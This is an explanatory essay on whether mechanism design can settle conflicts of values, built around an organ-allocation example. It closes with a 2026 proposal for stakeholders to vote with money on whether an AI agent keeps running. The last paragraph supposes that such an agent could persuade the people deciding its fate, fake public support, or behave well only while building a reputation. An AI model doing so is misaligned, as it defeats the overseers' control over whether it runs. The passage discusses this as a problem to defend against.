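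The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a reason to accept a result without first agreeing on what justice requires. People often need a common policy but disagree in good faith about what it should be. Waldron argues that a majority vote respects them because it gives each person's view equal weight and doesn't require anyone to pretend the losers were confused or selfish. The philosopher Thomas Christiano similarly argues that a democratic decision has authority because it treats people as equals in a way they can all see, so someone who defies it puts their own judgement above everyone else's.

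These arguments answer the regress well, which is fatal only if a rule needs everyone's consent before it binds anyone. By that standard no group could decide anything, and the status quo would lack consent too. The thirty can believe that waiting time should come first and still believe they should not sabotage a rule that 70 of 100 people chose in a fair vote.

Christiano holds, though, that equal treatment gives a majority no authority to take away a minority's vote or basic liberties, and that a majority's authority weakens when the same minority loses again and again. Under majority rule, the thirty lose every disputed case. Waldron and Christiano were also writing about democracies, where citizens can campaign, vote out a government and repeal its laws. A transplant service that chose its own 100 stakeholders, surveyed them once and built the answer into software would offer none of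 this. It could claim the authority of a vote only if it gave the people affected an equal say over the rule and a regular chance to reconsider it.

Even then, the losers may not accept a decision that deserves acceptance. Waldron and Christiano explain why losers ought to accept a result, but this does not show that they will.

### Trades that leave both sides better off

A compromise requires less than this, because each side only has to prefer it to deadlock. When the groups disagree about only one issue, every gain for one is a loss for the other. Adding a second issue can change that if the groups attach different importance to the two.

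Suppose the service also has a grant to spend. The seventy want equipment that keeps more donated organs usable, and the thirty want better dialysis for people who are waiting. Each group divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about each. The seventy give 80 to the allocation rule and 20 to the grant, while the thirty give 40 and 60. If the groups don't agree, the grant will lapse and surgeons will keep deciding case by case, which gives each group half of its points for allocation.

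| Outcome | Points for the seventy | Points for the thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 40 | 20 |
| Both issues split down the middle | 50 | 50 |
| Organs by life-years, grant for dialysis | 80 | 60 |
| Organs by waiting time, grant for equipment | 20 | 40 |
| The seventy win both issues | 100 | 0 |

Both groups prefer life-years with dialysis to deadlock and to splitting each issue in half. They can find this trade without changing their minds about what matters and without comparing one group's points with the other's, since each group looks only at its own column.

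The last row shows why the trade may never happen. If a simple majority decides, the seventy can win both issues and have no reason to bargain. If the service requires 80 votes out of 100, they need ten of the thirty and have to offer something. Whoever sets that threshold therefore decides how much weight the minority's objection carries. The thirty could also overstate how well deadlock suits them to hold out for more, and if both sides do this, they may miss a deal they both want.

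*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* looked for such deals in the far more bitter dispute between Israelis and Palestinians. It used representative samples of both publics to estimate how each valued 256 possible peace agreements. Both groups preferred 55 of them, about a fifth, to the status quo. The most popular included freedom of movement for everyone, unrestricted access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people. Deals with these elements were generally more popular than those that would create an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains.

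This is encouraging evidence that a deep conflict can leave room for compromise. But it comes from surveys, and leaders still have to sign and enforce a deal. The number of acceptable deals also depends on which elements the researchers offered. They also found that exposure to violence made agreement less likely.

### When people refuse to put a price on a value

Economists often use money as the second issue, because almost everyone wants it and it divides easily. Payments can also reveal how strongly people feel, which was hard to get them to report honestly under the earlier rules. Suppose each group states how much its preferred rule is worth to it. The group that states the higher amount gets its rule and pays the amount the other group stated to an outside charity.

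If the seventy value their rule at £70,000 and the thirty value theirs at £90,000, the organs are allocated by waiting time and the thirty pay £70,000. Neither group can gain by lying. The thirty would pay the same if they bid more, and might lose a rule worth £90,000 to them if they bid less. The seventy could win only by bidding more than £90,000, and would then pay £90,000 for a rule worth £70,000 to them.

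The method assumes that people can state a price. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. They connect this refusal to constitutive incommensurability, the idea that making the comparison itself damages the value. For example, someone who names a sum for which they would give up a friend shows that they are a poor friend.

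One of their experiments used a setting close to the organ example. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital manager deciding how to use limited resources (about 28 people per version, if they were evenly divided). In some versions, he faced a tragic trade-off, meaning a choice between two sacred values, here the life of Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, and the life of another patient. In others, he faced a taboo trade-off between Johnny's life and money.

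Tetlock and colleagues report that people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirm the threatened value. Their theory also predicts that observers will be angrier the longer a decision-maker thinks about a taboo trade-off, even if the final choice is right. If so, the transplant service could offend people just by asking for bids, whatever it then did with them.

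Many people would probably object. Econlib, an economics website, reports that 90% of those surveyed in Tetlock's research opposed markets in organs and in adoption. Paying to choose an allocation rule is different from buying a kidney, but a stakeholder who thinks money should have no influence over organs cannot honestly write down a figure. If they leave the form blank, the mechanism records a value of zero. A rich group could also outbid a poor one that cared more.

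These findings are strong evidence against using payments to settle conflicts over sacred values, but much weaker evidence against other trades. Choosing between life-years and waiting time is a tragic trade-off, since both sides are defending something that matters morally, and the deal over dialysis gives the thirty another way to help the same patients. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) also found that people often accept a taboo trade-off once it is reframed as routine or tragic. Their refusal is therefore less absolute than the definition of a sacred value suggests. A service should be careful about relying on this, because a skilful speaker could use the same reframing to get people to accept a payment they would reject if they saw it clearly.

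Evidence from violent conflicts supports the same conclusion but may not apply to hospitals. *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off devoted adversaries with material incentives could backfire, but it concerns some of the most committed fighters in lethal conflicts. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that the most direct neural evidence on sacred values also comes from people whom researchers chose for their extreme views. A nurse who thinks that a long wait gives a patient a strong claim may be willing to bargain.

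Some stakeholders will refuse any trade. If some of the thirty care more about the allocation rule than anything else, no improvement in dialysis could compensate them for losing the cases that surgeons now decide by waiting time. They would prefer deadlock, so a mechanism that relies on making each side better off could not win their agreement.

### Ending the disagreement, or living with it

The critics are right that mechanism design cannot be expected to settle a conflict of values, if settling it means ending the disagreement. Aggregation rules, lotteries and payments all work on preferences that people already have. If the seventy persuade the thirty, the persuasion settles the conflict, and the vote afterwards only records their agreement.

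A society may not need full agreement, though. *Ideal Justice and Rational Dissent* (2011) discusses two common strategies for dealing with dissent about justice: minimalism, which looks for a shared core, and proceduralism, which looks for fair procedures. Waldron and Christiano take the procedural approach. Rawls, in his later work, looked for a shared core in an overlapping consensus, where people with different religions and philosophies support the same basic political principles, each for their own reasons. Unlike parties to a truce, each group would keep to these principles even if it became strong enough to impose its own.

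The stakeholders in the organ example probably share such a core. A Christian surgeon and an atheist patient could both insist that nobody may buy a place on the list and that a patient's race must not count. A service can base many of its rules on this shared core, including some that no later majority may change.

But Rawls meant the consensus to cover a society's basic institutions, and it would leave many ordinary policies to political argument. Waldron also objects that people disagree about justice as deeply as they disagree about religion. The organ dispute supports his objection, because the seventy and the thirty disagree about what the service owes patients. The core narrows their conflict but does not settle the case of A and B.

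Chantal Mouffe, whose theory of agonism informs the design workshops that aim to preserve conflict, distrusts the search for consensus. In her view, every consensus reflects the power of those who shaped it and excludes someone, so calling it a settlement conceals who lost. People who cannot fight openly over a policy may also come to reject the whole institution. Neuman sees a related danger in language models, whose training can favour answers that acknowledge every perspective and recommend compromise. A single moderate answer may hide that groups hold incompatible values.

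Mouffe's argument succeeds against a service that presents its rule as what "the stakeholders" want, but it is much weaker against one that reports that 70 people wanted the rule and 30 opposed it.

An open record of who lost can change people's views as well as expose their conflict. If the service reported each year how many organs would have gone to someone else under a waiting-time rule, and what happened to the patients it passed over, the thirty might learn that the current rule affects 15 patients a year or 400, or that nearly all of them come from one region with slow referrals. Some of the seventy might then change their minds about the rule, and others might support an exception.

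The record also gives people something to appeal against. A patient could ask a panel to check whether the service had recorded the correct start date for their wait, which could correct an error without resolving the conflict of values. The thirty could ask for a new vote on the rule, which would come too late for anyone who had died waiting but could help later patients. Neither appeal works unless somebody has the authority to change the decision, because a service could otherwise publish excellent figures for years while ignoring every complaint.

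### A mechanism for governing AI agents

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, apply mechanism design to a conflict over an AI agent, meaning a system that acts with some independence after someone has deployed it. The people it affects decide together, in repeated periods, whether it may keep running. Those who benefit contribute to a fund for running the agent, and those whom it harms contribute to a fund for halting it. The mechanism measures the support for each side with a formula from a method called quadratic funding:

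$$S = \left(\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\right)^2$$

where $c_j$ is the contribution of person $j$. In their example, five supporters give 4 units each and one objector gives 36. The objector has given more than the supporters put together, but the supporters' score is $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$ and the objector's is 36, so the agent runs.

The agent runs only if an outside authority has certified it as safe, its support reaches a minimum, and that support exceeds the opposition by a set margin. Wider net support then gives it more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that no contribution can raise. The decision is a signed licence for the agent's chips, which stop when the budget runs out or the licence expires. This solves a practical problem that most voting rules ignore, because the agent's owner cannot disregard the result.

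Chandra and colleagues assume that someone has verified each participant as a distinct human being, and that people express their values through the size of their contributions. They prove three main results:

- People whom the agent harms contribute only to halting it. People who benefit contribute only to running it, provided that their contribution plus the bonus they would get if the agent were refused is no more than the agent is worth to them.
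- Nobody gains by delaying a contribution, as long as the others do not react to its timing.
- In the equilibrium they select, the agent starts exactly when its support, measured by the formula from what each person would be willing to stake, clears the minimum and the margin.

The last result also assumes that everyone knows how much the agent is worth to everyone else. It relies on people staking up to the full value they place on the outcome, which is a property of earlier crowdfunding mechanisms.

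The formula protects a broad group against one rich opponent, but it also requires a minority to give more to match a majority than simple addition would. Suppose 70 people support an agent, 30 oppose it, and everyone gives 1 unit. The scores are 4,900 and 900. To tie, each opponent would have to give about 5.4 units, compared with 2.3 under simple addition.

If the agent runs, the mechanism also spends the thirty objectors' contributions, along with everyone else's, on running and overseeing it. The proof of the last result treats a losing objector as no worse off for having contributed, which does not seem to fit these payment rules. Objectors get some protection in return. The deployer posts a bond, and if the agent causes verified harm, the money goes to the objectors it harmed. A harmed person who contributed nothing to the halting fund receives nothing.

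The model produces an enforceable decision. It also gives losers more reason to accept that decision than most systems do, through the bond, the right to challenge a finding about harm, and a new vote each period. It does little to help people find a compromise, since they vote for or against a single agent and have no second issue on which to trade concessions.

Chandra and colleagues explicitly leave several of the hardest questions about their mechanism to politics: who counts as a stakeholder, who holds the key that signs the licences, and who judges whether the agent caused harm. Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing power it used, but establishing harm requires an audit or something like a court. They therefore limit this part of the mechanism to agents whose results someone can credibly check, such as one that helps run an electricity grid, and call it unsuitable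 where harm is diffuse, delayed or contested. For this reason, they rate content moderation as only a medium fit.

Those limits would exclude an agent that allocated organs, because its decisions are irreversible and the seventy and the thirty would disagree about whether passing over patient B was a harm. The model works best where people disagree about whether to run an agent but can agree afterwards on what it did to them, which leaves out many conflicts of values.

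Chandra and colleagues identify manipulation as the central open problem. Unlike a bridge, a capable agent could persuade the people who decide its future, fake public support, or behave well only while it is building a reputation. Rules that take preferences as given would weigh a view the agent planted the same as one people reached on their own. Chandra and colleagues suggest partial defences, such as basing compensation on verified outcomes rather than opinion, but have no proof that any mechanism would resist manipulation.
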